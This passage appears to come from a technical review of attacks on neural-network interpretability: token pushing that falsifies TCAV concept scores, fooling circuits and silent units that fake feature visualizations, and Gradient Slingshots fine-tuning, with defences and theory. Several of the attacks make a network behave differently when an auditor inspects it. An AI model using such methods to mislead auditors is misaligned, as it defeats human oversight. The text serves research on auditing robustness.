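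The untargeted attack can hide a concept in sampling noise. In the two-unit example with people in plain clothes as the non-concept set, suppose the attack moves the concept mean nine tenths of the way to (0, 1). The new mean is (0.2, 1.1) and the new vector is (0.2, 0.1), which has the same direction as before but a tenth of the length. The vector also contains sampling noise from the non-concept pictures. If each unit varies independently across those pictures with a standard deviation of 1, a set of 50 gives the sensitivity a random error of about 0.2. Before the attack, the true sensitivity was 1, so the sign was reliable. After the attack it is 0.1, and the sign comes out wrong in about 31% of runs. In a real network, the pictures also can't move straight towards μ, so the vector probably changes direction as well.

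Token pushing is easier to compute than the attacks on saliency maps because it needs only the first derivatives of the activations. Its success depends on how far a small change to the picture can move a hidden activation, which is the same weakness that ordinary adversarial examples exploit. It doesn't depend on curvature in the way the saliency map attacks did.

### What happened to stripes and corgis

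Most of the experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Brown and Kvinge took 40 concept pictures at a time from the Describable Textures Dataset, a public collection of textures, and fitted the concept vector 70 times, each time against a different set of 50 random ImageNet pictures. They used a variant of the TCAV score called the magnitude score, which depends on the size of the sensitivities as well as their sign, so its values can't be read as a percentage of zebra photographs.

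They aimed seven attacks at different layers, including the final class scores, and after each attack measured the importance of "striped" for "zebra" at four layers, from shallow to deep.

| Concept pictures | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at the same layer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
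| Range over all seven attacks | 0.17–0.37 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.18–0.44 |

Every attack lowered the score at every layer, by between about a third and three quarters, so the attacker didn't need to know which layer the analyst would examine. At each of the four layers, the largest effect came from an attack that wasn't aimed at that layer, although the differences between attacks are often within the margin of error. The margins of error also grew, from between 0.01 and 0.04 for unaltered pictures to between 0.03 and 0.11 for the attacks on hidden layers, as one would expect if the attacks make the vector more sensitive to sampling noise.

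Adding random noise to the concept pictures had a clear effect at one layer, mixed3b, and little effect at the other three. Brown and Kvinge conclude that TCAV is brittle even without an attacker, but the evidence is weak for this score.

The size of the effect varies with the class and concept. For "scaly" and four kinds of snake, the scores fell significantly overall, but for the green snake the drop at mixed3b was marginal. The attack also worked on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise bird species, with concepts such as bill shape. It also worked on relative TCAV, which compares two concepts by fitting the vector against pictures of the other concept instead of random ones. Before the attack on the striped pictures, "striped" was more important for zebras than "dotted" or "zigzagged". Afterwards, "dotted" was far more important than "striped" at all three layers tested, and "zigzagged" was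 also more important, though only slightly at two of them.

For the targeted attack, Brown and Kvinge chose three concepts that should have little to do with honeycombs (corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures) and pushed the example images of each towards the centroid of honeycomb textures. The scores of all three concepts for the class "honeycomb" rose, so corgis appeared to matter when the network recognised a honeycomb.

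The targeted attack also worked for He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), who in *GCAV* pushed pictures of dots towards stripes in the same network. At the attacked layer, the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52, which is close to neutral, to 0.96. The average over all the layers they tested rose from 0.46 to 0.75.

An attacker may not have the analyst's network, so Brown and Kvinge altered the striped pictures using InceptionV1 and tested them on MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The "striped" score for zebras fell significantly at all three MobileNetV2 layers they tested and at four of the five transformer blocks, which they call moderate transferability. This suggests that altering a public set of pictures once could mislead analysts of many networks, although the test covered only one concept and one class.

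The usual safeguards don't help much. Kim and colleagues refit the vector against fresh random pictures, which protects against an unlucky batch. But the altered concept pictures are in every run, so a targeted attack should produce a consistently false result. Kim and colleagues also check a vector by synthesising a picture that activates it strongly. Brown and Kvinge tried this with vectors from altered pictures of stripes, honeycombs and scales. The synthesised pictures had some unnatural colours but still resembled the original concepts, so an analyst would probably have accepted the vectors. Brown and Kvinge describe these checks as small experiments and ran them only against the untargeted attack.

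### Faceted feature visualization

Some units respond to several unrelated things, for example boats and cats' legs, and an ordinary feature visualization may show only one of them or a blend. Faceted feature visualization uses a concept vector to steer the search towards one of the unit's meanings. It looks for the picture x that maximises

a(x) + v · (h(x) ⊙ ∇a(x)),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) the activations of the layer in which the concept vector v lies, ∇a(x) the gradient of a with respect to those activations, and ⊙ entry-by-entry multiplication. The first term alone is ordinary feature visualization, without its penalty on unnatural pictures. The product h(x) ⊙ ∇a(x) estimates how much each activation contributes to the unit, and the dot product with v rewards pictures in which the contribution comes from the concept.

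Manipulating an ordinary feature visualization requires changing the network, but a faceted visualization depends on example images of a concept, so token pushing can manipulate it by altering those images. Brown and Kvinge made faceted visualizations, steered towards "striped", of every channel in four layers of InceptionV1. They reused the same kind of altered images without adapting the attack to faceted visualization. In one example with stripes and one with dots, the visualizations resembled the concept before the attack but not after it.

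They compared whole sets of visualizations using a variant of the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how differently another image network responds to two sets of pictures. The visualizations from two runs with different sets of unaltered concept pictures were 0.26 apart. The visualizations from altered pictures were 1.39 and 1.34 away from those two runs. On its face, the effect is large.

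Random noise, however, changed the visualizations nearly as much as the attack did. Brown and Kvinge report that concept pictures with plain Gaussian noise gave visualizations 1.21 and 1.14 away from the clean runs, and only 0.36 away from the attack visualizations. Ordinary visualizations, which use no concept at all, were 1.08 and 0.96 away from the clean runs. Anything that disturbs the concept pictures seems to make the method lose the concept, and the optimised change adds fairly little. The remark about brittleness is therefore well supported for faceted visualization. For the "striped" TCAV scores, though, noise left them mostly unchanged, while the attack cut them by at least a third.

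### The other half of the vector

Brown and Kvinge altered only the concept images, but they note that an attacker could also target the non-concept images. An analyst studying stripes, for example, usually chooses the striped images carefully but uses whatever random images are at hand for the non-concept set.

Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept vector as a random vector, because it would come out differently with another sample of pictures. For the difference of two averages, with m concept pictures and n non-concept pictures, they derive

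mean of v = μ_c − μ_n

covariance of v = Σ_c/m + Σ_n/n,

where μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the activations over all possible concept pictures, and μ_n and Σ_n are the same for non-concept pictures.

The covariance describes how much the concept vector varies with the random choice of pictures, and it shrinks as the analyst adds pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau proved a similar result for vectors fitted by logistic regression. If the concept pictures stay fixed, using ten times as many random pictures cuts the variance to about a tenth. They confirmed this on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models.

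The mean contains μ_n, which depends on where the non-concept pictures come from, however many pictures are used. With a million photographs of fences and ploughed fields, the vector in the two-unit example is very close to (1, 2), but the sensitivity still has the opposite sign from the one that photographs of people in plain clothes would give. The choice of dataset also matters in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept from different datasets could have low cosine similarity.

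The attack that Schnoor and colleagues propose starts from the classes whose scores the attacker wants to falsify. For each class k, the attacker picks a sign sₖ that the sensitivities should avoid, and then minimises

Σₖ (number of pictures x in class k for which sₖ · (x · v) > 0),

where x stands for the picture's activations. Counting is not differentiable, so they replace each count with a smooth sigmoid curve. They tried it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with three classes and two different choices of signs. The distributions of the sensitivities moved with the choice of signs, and so did the TCAV scores.

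The attack by Schnoor and colleagues shows that some vector v gives the false scores, which is not very surprising in a layer with many dimensions. It does not show whether any set of pictures would lead an analyst to that vector, although they present the attack as an illustration of how much depends on the non-concept pictures. The quantity they minimise contains v but no non-concept pictures, and they describe the attack as one on the latent space, meaning the activations.

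By the formula for the mean, an attacker who wants a chosen direction w needs non-concept pictures whose mean activation is μ_c − t·w for some positive t. This is always possible with full control over the activations, but may not be with real pictures. An attacker could still select suitable photographs from a large collection, or alter photographs to move their activations towards that point, as Brown and Kvinge do. Selection alone would leave no altered pixels to find, and a company that supplies its own "random" pictures to an auditor could do it quietly.

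### When the pictures under study are altered

The fourth ingredient is the set of pictures whose classification the analyst wants to explain. Kim and colleagues tested this case in an appendix to their original paper. They made adversarial pictures from random noise and from random photographs without zebras by moving every colour value once in the direction that raised the "zebra" score. The network then classified them as zebras (100% for the noise, 99% for the photographs).

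The "striped" concept scores highly for real zebra pictures. The distribution of TCAV scores was different for both kinds of adversarial picture, even though these pictures fooled the network. Kim and colleagues suggest recording the usual concept scores for each class and raising an alert when a suspicious picture has different scores, though they admit that this may not be enough for a real defence.

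The test was easy because the attacker was trying to change only the prediction. An attacker who knew about the alert could also push the hidden activations towards those of real zebra photographs, using the same procedure that Brown and Kvinge apply to concept pictures. Kim and colleagues did not try such an attack.

### Attempts at a more robust TCAV

Most proposed improvements deal with sampling noise. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) ranked test pictures by their sensitivity to a concept and measured what share of the pictures with the concept the ranking retrieved (recall). With the concept "tail" and the classifier VGG16, recall of cat pictures ranged from 18% to 86% over 50 random seeds.

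Their first remedy moves every concept input and every random input slightly in the direction that strengthens the network's own prediction for it. This tends to push the two groups apart, making them easier to separate. They also average the vectors from ten classifiers, each fitted to different random examples. For "tail" on VGG16, the standard deviation of recall fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points, and mean recall rose from 52% to 81%. A second version also draws the non-concept activations from directions orthogonal to all the concept activations. It did better in some tests but was usually less stable, and these activations need not correspond to any real image.

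These gains may reflect the baseline more than TCAV in general. Soni and colleagues describe their non-concept inputs as random tensors, not photographs. A classifier can separate photographs of cats' tails from random tensors just by recognising photographs, and a vector that represents "photograph" would be poor at finding tails. The reported figures also contain a mistake, since the results for the concept "fur" are identical to the last digit for VGG16 and AlexNet.

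The method is called "adversarial" because of how it shifts its examples, and it does not defend against altered concept pictures. In their one experiment with attacks, Soni and colleagues changed the test pictures until the network misclassified them, and found that these pictures stayed closer to the new vector than to the original one.

A different instability comes from the TCAV score itself, which counts only signs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stops falling as the number of random pictures grows, even though the concept vector keeps getting more precise. They attribute this to pictures whose true sensitivity is zero or nearly zero, because even a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. They recommend splitting the random pictures into several smaller sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to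 the number of runs.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting the pictures. They fit one vector to all of them and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ the cumulative normal curve and α its steepness. At α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 give votes of 0.54 and 0.46, where ordinary TCAV would give 1 and 0. A sensitivity of 0.5 still gives a vote of almost 1. Under a Gaussian model, they show that one choice of α gives the same average score as many separate runs, with no more variance. Another choice makes the vote equal to the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive.

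None of this protects against a false concept vector. If corgi pictures have been altered to produce the activations of honeycombs, the true sensitivity is positive, and estimating it more accurately only makes the false result look more reliable.

Among the designers of these methods, only He, Sinha and colleagues tested theirs against token pushing. They noticed that TCAV scores for the same concept vary a lot from layer to layer, and combined the concept vectors of all layers into one. An autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's vectors to a common size, a second network aligns the vectors of the same concept across layers, and a third fuses them. A decoder then converts the fused vector back into one vector per layer, which can be used in the ordinary TCAV calculation.

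In the test with dots and zebras, the score at the attacked layer rose from 0.38 to 0.49 with the fused vector, compared with 0.52 to 0.96 without it. The average over layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, compared with 0.46 to 0.75. With the fused vector, the score at the attacked layer stayed just below neutral, but on average dots went from counting against zebra to counting slightly for it. Some of this stability comes from the training, which explicitly penalises differences between the layers' scores. The attack was also aimed at a single layer, as if the attacker did not know about the fusion, and He and colleagues report only this one concept and class. An attacker could instead minimise the sum of the distances for several layers. This would probably work better, since attacks aimed at one layer already carried over to others in Brown and Kvinge's experiments.

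A simpler precaution is to publish both sets of pictures with checksums, so that anyone can check that they haven't changed since. Checksums can't reveal changes made before the analyst collected the pictures. Collecting another set independently would help with that, but disagreement between the original and the new set would not prove tampering, because unaltered sets also disagree.

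## Networks rewired to produce false feature visualizations

An ordinary feature visualization uses no concept examples, so an attacker must change the network to produce a false one. Geirhos and colleagues did this in two ways, both by adding parts to a trained classifier.

Both edits exploit the same freedom off the data manifold that allowed retrained networks to have false saliency maps.

### A unit with two modes

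In the last layer of Inception-V1, one unit (F) responds to feathers and another (D) to donuts. An attacker wants to build a new unit, A, that gives the same output as F on every photograph but whose visualization shows a donut.

Three more units make this possible. E is a small classifier that looks at the input picture and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. B and C act as gates:

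B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as the maximum values of D and F. The table shows the calculation for four inputs, using k = 100 and made-up activations.

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 1 | 12 | ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 | ReLU(12 − 0) = 12 | 12 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 15 | 2 | ReLU(15 − 100) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 0) = 2 | 2 |
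| Noise at the start of a search | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | ReLU(0.5 − 0) = 0.5 | ReLU(0.3 − 100) = 0 | 0.5 |
| Image late in the search | 0 | 40 | 3 | ReLU(40 − 0) = 40 | ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 | 40 |

A has the same output as F on photographs and the same output as D during the search. While E is 0, gate C is on the flat part of its ReLU and passes no gradient, so every step that increases A also increases D, and the search ends at an image of a donut.

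k has to be large enough. With k = 10, the donut photograph would give B = 5 and A = 7, so donuts would count towards "feather". E also has to be close to 0 or 1. If it output 0.5 with k = 100, both gates would close and A would be 0 whatever the picture showed. In the formal version of the circuit, E is exactly 0 or 1, so it also adds no gradient of its own.

Geirhos and colleagues write the second gate as max(0, F + kE − k), the same expression as above. In one line of their proof of a more general result, they feed C the opposite of E. That wiring would give D + F during the search and 0 on photographs, so it is evidently a slip.

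Only E, which distinguishes photographs from visualization images, needs training. Geirhos and colleagues used a network of six small convolutional layers and trained it on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 472,500 images taken from visualization searches, at stages from the initial noise to the finished picture. E correctly classified 99.49% of held-out images, which included images from searches for units not used in training.

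They then built a copy of the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each class showed the visualization of the class 100 places away in the list. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, and top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the loss to the photographs that E misjudges. The edited network gave the same answer as the original on 99.52% of 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same classes, and on 98.62% of pictures from NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes.

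Geirhos and colleagues also produced a false picture without taking it from another unit. They replaced D with a single filter as large as the whole input and set its weights to the pixel values of the *Mona Lisa*. Such a filter responds most strongly to a picture that matches it, so the visualization came out as a distorted *Mona Lisa*.

### How hard the circuit is to get around

An auditor may not be able to evade E by changing the visualization settings. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the jittering, scaling and rotation that the standard recipe applies between steps, the pictures looked quite different, but E recognised them as reliably as before. Although E was trained only on images from Inception-V1, it also recognised visualizations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 99.19% accuracy.

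They also prove that the circuit works with any search procedure, provided that the search never passes through any of the photographs. That condition fails if the auditor starts from a photograph. E would then output 1, A would copy F, and the first steps would make the picture more feathery. The later steps depend on when E stops classifying the picture as a photograph.

The auditor could also inspect the wiring. Units D and F keep their true visualizations, and a classifier that runs straight from the pixels to the last layer would be unusual in Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to build a detector for any known trick, but they expect attackers to respond with new ones. Attackers can also manipulate a visualization without adding units, as Bareeva and colleagues (2024) do by fine-tuning the network in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*.

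### Filters that photographs never trigger

The second edit uses the size of the activation instead of a classifier. A finished visualization usually activates its unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so a component that switches on only at very high activations will affect only the search for the visualization.

Geirhos and colleagues call such components silent units. They take a standard block of a ResNet-50, with output y, and add a second filter to it:

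ȳ = y + Δy, where Δy = ReLU(Conv(x, Θ̄) + b) and Θ̄ = αΘ + βΘ⊥.

Here x is the block's input, Θ is the block's original filter, and Θ⊥ is an orthogonal filter that encodes the attacker's picture. The weights α and β set how much of each filter goes into the new one. The bias b is negative and large enough to cancel the new filter's strongest response to natural images, so Δy is zero on all of them.

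A block with two inputs, u and w, shows why the mixture needs both parts. Let the original filter read only u, and let the attacker's direction be w. Suppose that on photographs u never exceeds 10 and w stays between −1 and 1. With α = 1, β = 5 and b = −15,

y = ReLU(u)

Δy = ReLU(u + 5w − 15).

The largest value of u + 5w on any photograph is 15, so Δy stays inactive on all of them. A search that starts near u = 1, w = 0 at first follows only the gradient of y, which is (1, 0), so u increases. Once u passes 15, Δy becomes active and the total gradient becomes (2, 5). From then on w grows two and a half times as fast as u, and the attacker's direction comes to dominate the image. Without the αΘ part, increasing u would not move the search towards the region where the new filter is active.

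Geirhos and colleagues did this to a layer with 512 units, and all 512 visualizations came out nearly identical. Neither top-1 nor top-5 accuracy changed, and the edited network gave the same answer as the original on all 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images and all 5,878 NINCO images. This result is much cleaner than the fooling circuit's, because that circuit has to classify each input and can misclassify it.

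The trick also worked on an earlier layer and on several layers at once. It worked even when the search started from a photograph, because the search still ends at activations that photographs don't reach.

Fooling the visualizations was slightly harder on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, where visualizations and photographs activate units more similarly and some photographs activate a unit more than its visualization does. Geirhos and colleagues had to let the new filters switch on for the top 1% of natural activations, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. Another possible defence, which they raise, is to stop the search at a moderate activation instead of maximizing it. An attacker who expected this could lower the threshold too, but the network would lose some accuracy. A lower threshold would also change which photographs activate the unit most, the kind of manipulation that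 Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues study in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*.

### Visualizations inside an unmodified network

Few networks are built to deceive an auditor. But in the fooling circuit, photographs and visualizations reach the same unit by different routes, and this could also happen in an ordinary network without anyone intending it. Geirhos and colleagues tested for it in an unmodified Inception-V1.

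They used the last layer, because it is known what each unit there should respond to. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations of two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

- s_same, for two photographs of the same class;
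- s_diff, for two photographs of different classes;
- s_vis, for a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

They then rescaled the result, which amounts to

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A value of 1 means that, in this layer, the visualization is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is. A value of 0 means that it is no more similar to a cat photograph than a picture of a pizza is. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so the analysis used a sample of pairs from ten random classes, with ten visualizations for each class.

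The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other correlation measures gave the same result. A mismatch in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a visualization may well have unnatural colours and edges and still show the right objects. But the similarity was also low in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects according to the article *Feature Visualization*.

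The network might process any unfamiliar picture differently, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO to set the two reference levels. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same class from these sets much more similarly than it processed a visualization and a photograph. Either unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, or visualizations are less familiar to the network than pictures of things it was never trained on.

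The test has weaknesses. A layer of Inception-V1 can have 800,000 activations, and the correlation includes all of them, though most probably have little to do with cats. A visualization could activate the few units that matter for "cat" as photographs do and still score close to 0 because the other activations differ. The rescaling is also unstable where s_same and s_diff are nearly equal, so Geirhos and colleagues left out a few layers. The result is therefore good evidence that visualizations put the network as a whole into an unusual state, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong features.

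*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test and again found that standard visualizations did badly. It then proposed a search that does better. The search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where a(x) is the unit's activation and h(x) the activations of an early layer. The penalty keeps the image close to the photograph in the network's own terms. (The full recipe also crops the image at random and adds noise.) With a suitable λ, the resulting images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other.

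A score above that of real photographs is suspicious, and it shows that passing the test proves little, because the penalty favors activations like those of a photograph, which is close to what the test measures. In one example from *Feature Accentuation*, the search starts from a photograph of an iguana and optimizes for the class "school bus". It adds school bus features to the picture, although the network detected nothing like a school bus in the iguana. The paper recommends showing only the regions that mattered to the unit in the original photograph. Geirhos and colleagues give another example of an undeserved pass. If a unit responds to grass and the visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the similarity will be high and the viewer will conclude that the unit detects cows.

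### Two extremes do not determine a function

Better search procedures still look for the input that activates the unit most. Geirhos and colleagues ask what someone could learn from that input even if the search worked perfectly.

Let f be a unit's activation as a function of the picture, scaled so that pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization provides the picture x_max with the highest activation, the picture x_min with the lowest, and their activations f_max and f_min. A viewer, or any other procedure, then uses these to predict f(x) for other pictures x. Geirhos and colleagues call this predictor a decoder and judge it by its largest error over all possible inputs.

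A decoder that ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never off by more than half the range. Provably, no decoder is guaranteed to do better, because for every decoder and every function f, there is another function f′ with the same four items on which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range.

Two functions of a single input x between 0 and 1 are enough to show why:

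f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0 and f₂ is already 1. A decoder that receives the same information about both functions has to make the same prediction for both, so its prediction at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. It also can't determine whether the activation there is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

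In this example, f₁ has its minimum everywhere from 0 to 0.5, so a search for the minimum could stop at any of these points. Tilting the flat parts of both functions fixes this. If f₁ rises to 0.01 at the midpoint and f₂ to 0.99, each has exactly one minimum and one maximum, and the unavoidable error drops only to 0.49.

Each function uses one ReLU unit and rises steadily from left to right, so it doesn't help the viewer to know that f is a neural network or that it never decreases. The table gives the results for the classes of function that Geirhos and colleagues consider.

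| What the viewer knows about f | Can they predict f(x), even roughly? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | Only if L is small |
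| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee. A viewer may still predict a particular unit correctly.

With one input, two points determine a straight line, which explains the "yes". The condition on L works similarly. If the two extremes are 1 apart and their values differ by 1, then L = 1 allows only the straight line between them, while L = 2 allows both f₁ and f₂. For convex functions the unavoidable error is smaller, a quarter of the range instead of half.

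The entry for linear functions of several inputs is more surprising. Consider

g₁(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

g₂(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9.

Both g₁ and g₂ have their minimum, 0, at (0, 1) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 0). At (1, 1), g₁ is 0.9 and g₂ is 0.1. Because each input is limited to the range from 0 to 1, the maximum always lies in a corner, and which corner depends only on the sign of each weight.

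This entry assumes a search without the penalty on unnatural pictures that real visualizations use. If the search maximises w · x − λ‖x‖² without limits on x, its answer is w/(2λ), proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty can make linear functions predictable in this way. It doesn't fix the method for networks in general, since even a penalised search returns one picture, and the function can still behave in many ways on other inputs.

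### How much the theorem demands

The theorem sets a high standard for understanding, because its decoder has to be right about every possible input, and nearly all of those look like static. An engineer who wants to know how a unit responds to photographs might not need a decoder that is right about other inputs.

For that more modest aim, guarantees do exist. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study methods that label a unit by comparing its activations with a list of candidate concepts on a set of sampled pictures. Suppose that the score for a concept is the share of pictures on which "the unit is active" and "the concept is present" agree. With n pictures and |C| candidate concepts, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score lies within

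√(log(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of the score over the whole population that the pictures come from. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.023.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the evidence is different. Yan and colleagues use the unit's activations on thousands of pictures, including weak activations, and their guarantee covers only pictures of the same kind. For unit A in the fooling circuit, a label based on photographs would be "feather", which is correct for photographs, and only someone who looked at the visualization would be misled.

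The guarantee is only as useful as the score it applies to. If the score is simple agreement, a unit that is active on one picture in a thousand scores 99.9% for a concept that never occurs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by deleting half of the correct concept labels or adding false ones. Only five scores, not including simple agreement, reliably changed in response.

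One of the failures is a practical version of the problem with extremes, because raters often judge a label using only the inputs that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine showing six pictures to a unit that responds to pets: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit the three pictures that activate the unit, so both labels get a perfect score. Dividing the number of pictures that both activate the unit and show the concept by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Computing this ratio requires also checking the pictures that don't activate the unit.

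The theorem is also a worst-case result over functions. For every unit that a viewer interprets correctly, there is another with the same visualization that the viewer would misinterpret, but ordinary training may seldom produce the second one. Geirhos and colleagues say they can't settle this without a much better theory of which networks training produces.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants synthesised images that activate a unit in Inception-V1 strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With natural reference images, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

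So this network's visualizations do carry information about photographs, which one would not expect from the theorem alone. But the task was much easier than the theorem's, because the two photographs came from the very top and very bottom of the unit's range, with none from the middle, where f₁ and f₂ differ. Geirhos and colleagues add that a viewer cannot know in advance whether the visualization describes a given unit well.

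They looked for a property that might distinguish the two kinds. If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should do better on units that are closer to linear. For 84 units of Inception-V1 with existing data on how well people understood them, they started a search from natural images and measured the angle between the gradients of successive steps. This is a rough measure of curvature, the same property that makes saliency maps unstable. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were easier for people to understand (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation was weaker over the whole search, and how far the search strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with people's understanding (0.02, p = 0.86). They call the finding very preliminary, which seems right given that it was one success among several measures.

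### Visualizations for exploration

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful. In their conference poster, they recommend it for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. For example, feathers in a visualization suggest a hypothesis to test on photographs. The researchers advise outside auditors who did not train the model, such as regulators, not to rely on visualizations at all. They advise developers of new visualization methods to run the similarity test, and everyone else to look at real images alongside the synthesised ones, although an attacker can manipulate the real images too.

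The advice for auditors is well supported, since silent units changed a whole layer's visualizations without reducing the network's accuracy. The case against visualizations is weaker for a researcher who trained the network, because it relies on an ambiguous similarity test and a worst case that may be rare. People's 82% score with visualizations also shows that they learn something from them. Their 92% score with natural images is probably a better reason not to rely on visualizations alone.

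For the longer term Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: build networks with more structure, so that stronger guarantees apply, or give up on maximising activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the latter route. They replace the single best picture with samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation to be explained and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images. As β grows, images that activate the unit become more common. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. To draw the samples, Zhou and colleagues steer an image generator towards higher activation, and they apply the method to features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained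 on the vision model DINOv3.

A natural-looking sample reflects the generator as well as the network under study. But using a generator would make the fooling circuit much less useful. If the samples look like photographs, E outputs 1, A copies F, and the auditor sees feathers. To deceive this auditor, the attacker would have to change the unit's response to realistic images, where a change is more likely to affect the network's predictions.

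## Fine-tuned networks that steer feature visualization to a chosen image

An auditor can spot a fooling circuit or silent units by inspecting the network's architecture. Fine-tuning changes only the values of existing weights, and an auditor without the original network can't tell from the weights alone that someone has changed them.

Bareeva and colleagues (paper revised January 2026) call their fine-tuning attack Gradient Slingshots. The attacker picks a unit and a target image, then retrains the network until a search for the unit's visualization ends near the target, while trying to keep the unit's response to photographs unchanged.

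### The path of the search

The attack works because the start of the search is predictable. Most searches adjust a picture's frequency components instead of its pixels, which gives smoother results. Let q be the list of those components and η(q) the picture they produce. The usual software starts q from random noise centred on zero, so an attacker knows roughly where every search will begin. Bareeva and colleagues define three regions in the space of q:

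- the slingshot zone, a ball around the expected starting point;
- the landing zone, a ball around qᵗ, the components of the target image;
- the tunnel, made up of every straight line from a point in the slingshot zone to a point in the landing zone.

Inside the tunnel, the attacker wants the unit's activation to be

φ(q) = C − (γ/2)‖qᵗ − q‖²,

where C and γ are constants. This is a dome with its top at the target. Its gradient is γ(qᵗ − q), which points straight at the target from everywhere and is longest far away from it. Outside the tunnel the unit keeps its original activation, and photographs lie almost entirely outside.

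The convergence proof is short. A search with step size ε moves from q to

q + εγ(qᵗ − q) = (1 − εγ)q + εγqᵗ.

If εγ is between 0 and 1, each new point lies on the line segment between the old point and the target. The path therefore stays on the segment from the starting point to the target. This segment lies in the tunnel, so the dome formula holds at every step. Each step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − εγ. If εγ = 0.1, 90% of the original distance remains after one step, 35% after ten and about 0.5% after 50.

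Bareeva and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that classifies points in a plane. All the training points lie within 5 units of the origin, while the search's expected starting point, (15, −20), and the target, (20, −10), are both more than 20 units from it. After fine-tuning, the activations of the training points are largely unchanged, but a search that begins near the expected starting point climbs to the target.

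The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, without the jittering and rotation that practical searches use. Its condition on the step size also fails in some of the experiments. For ResNet-50, γ is 200 and the step size ε is 0.01, so εγ = 2, and plain ascent would jump back and forth across the target without getting closer. The actual searches avoid this by limiting the length of the gradient and using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step lengths. The evidence that the attack works on large networks is therefore experimental.

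### Putting the dome into the weights

The fine-tuning minimises αL_P + (1 − α)L_M, where L_M is the manipulation loss, L_P the preservation loss, and α sets the balance between them. To compute L_M, the attacker samples points q from the tunnel and averages

‖∇f(q) − γ(qᵗ − q)‖²,

the squared difference between the unit's actual gradient and the gradient of the dome. Minimising this requires second derivatives, as the attacks on saliency maps did. For transformers, Bareeva and colleagues compare the activations with φ(q) instead of comparing gradients. This is much faster (a minute for a vision transformer, against three hours for ResNet-50), but it was less effective on convolutional networks.

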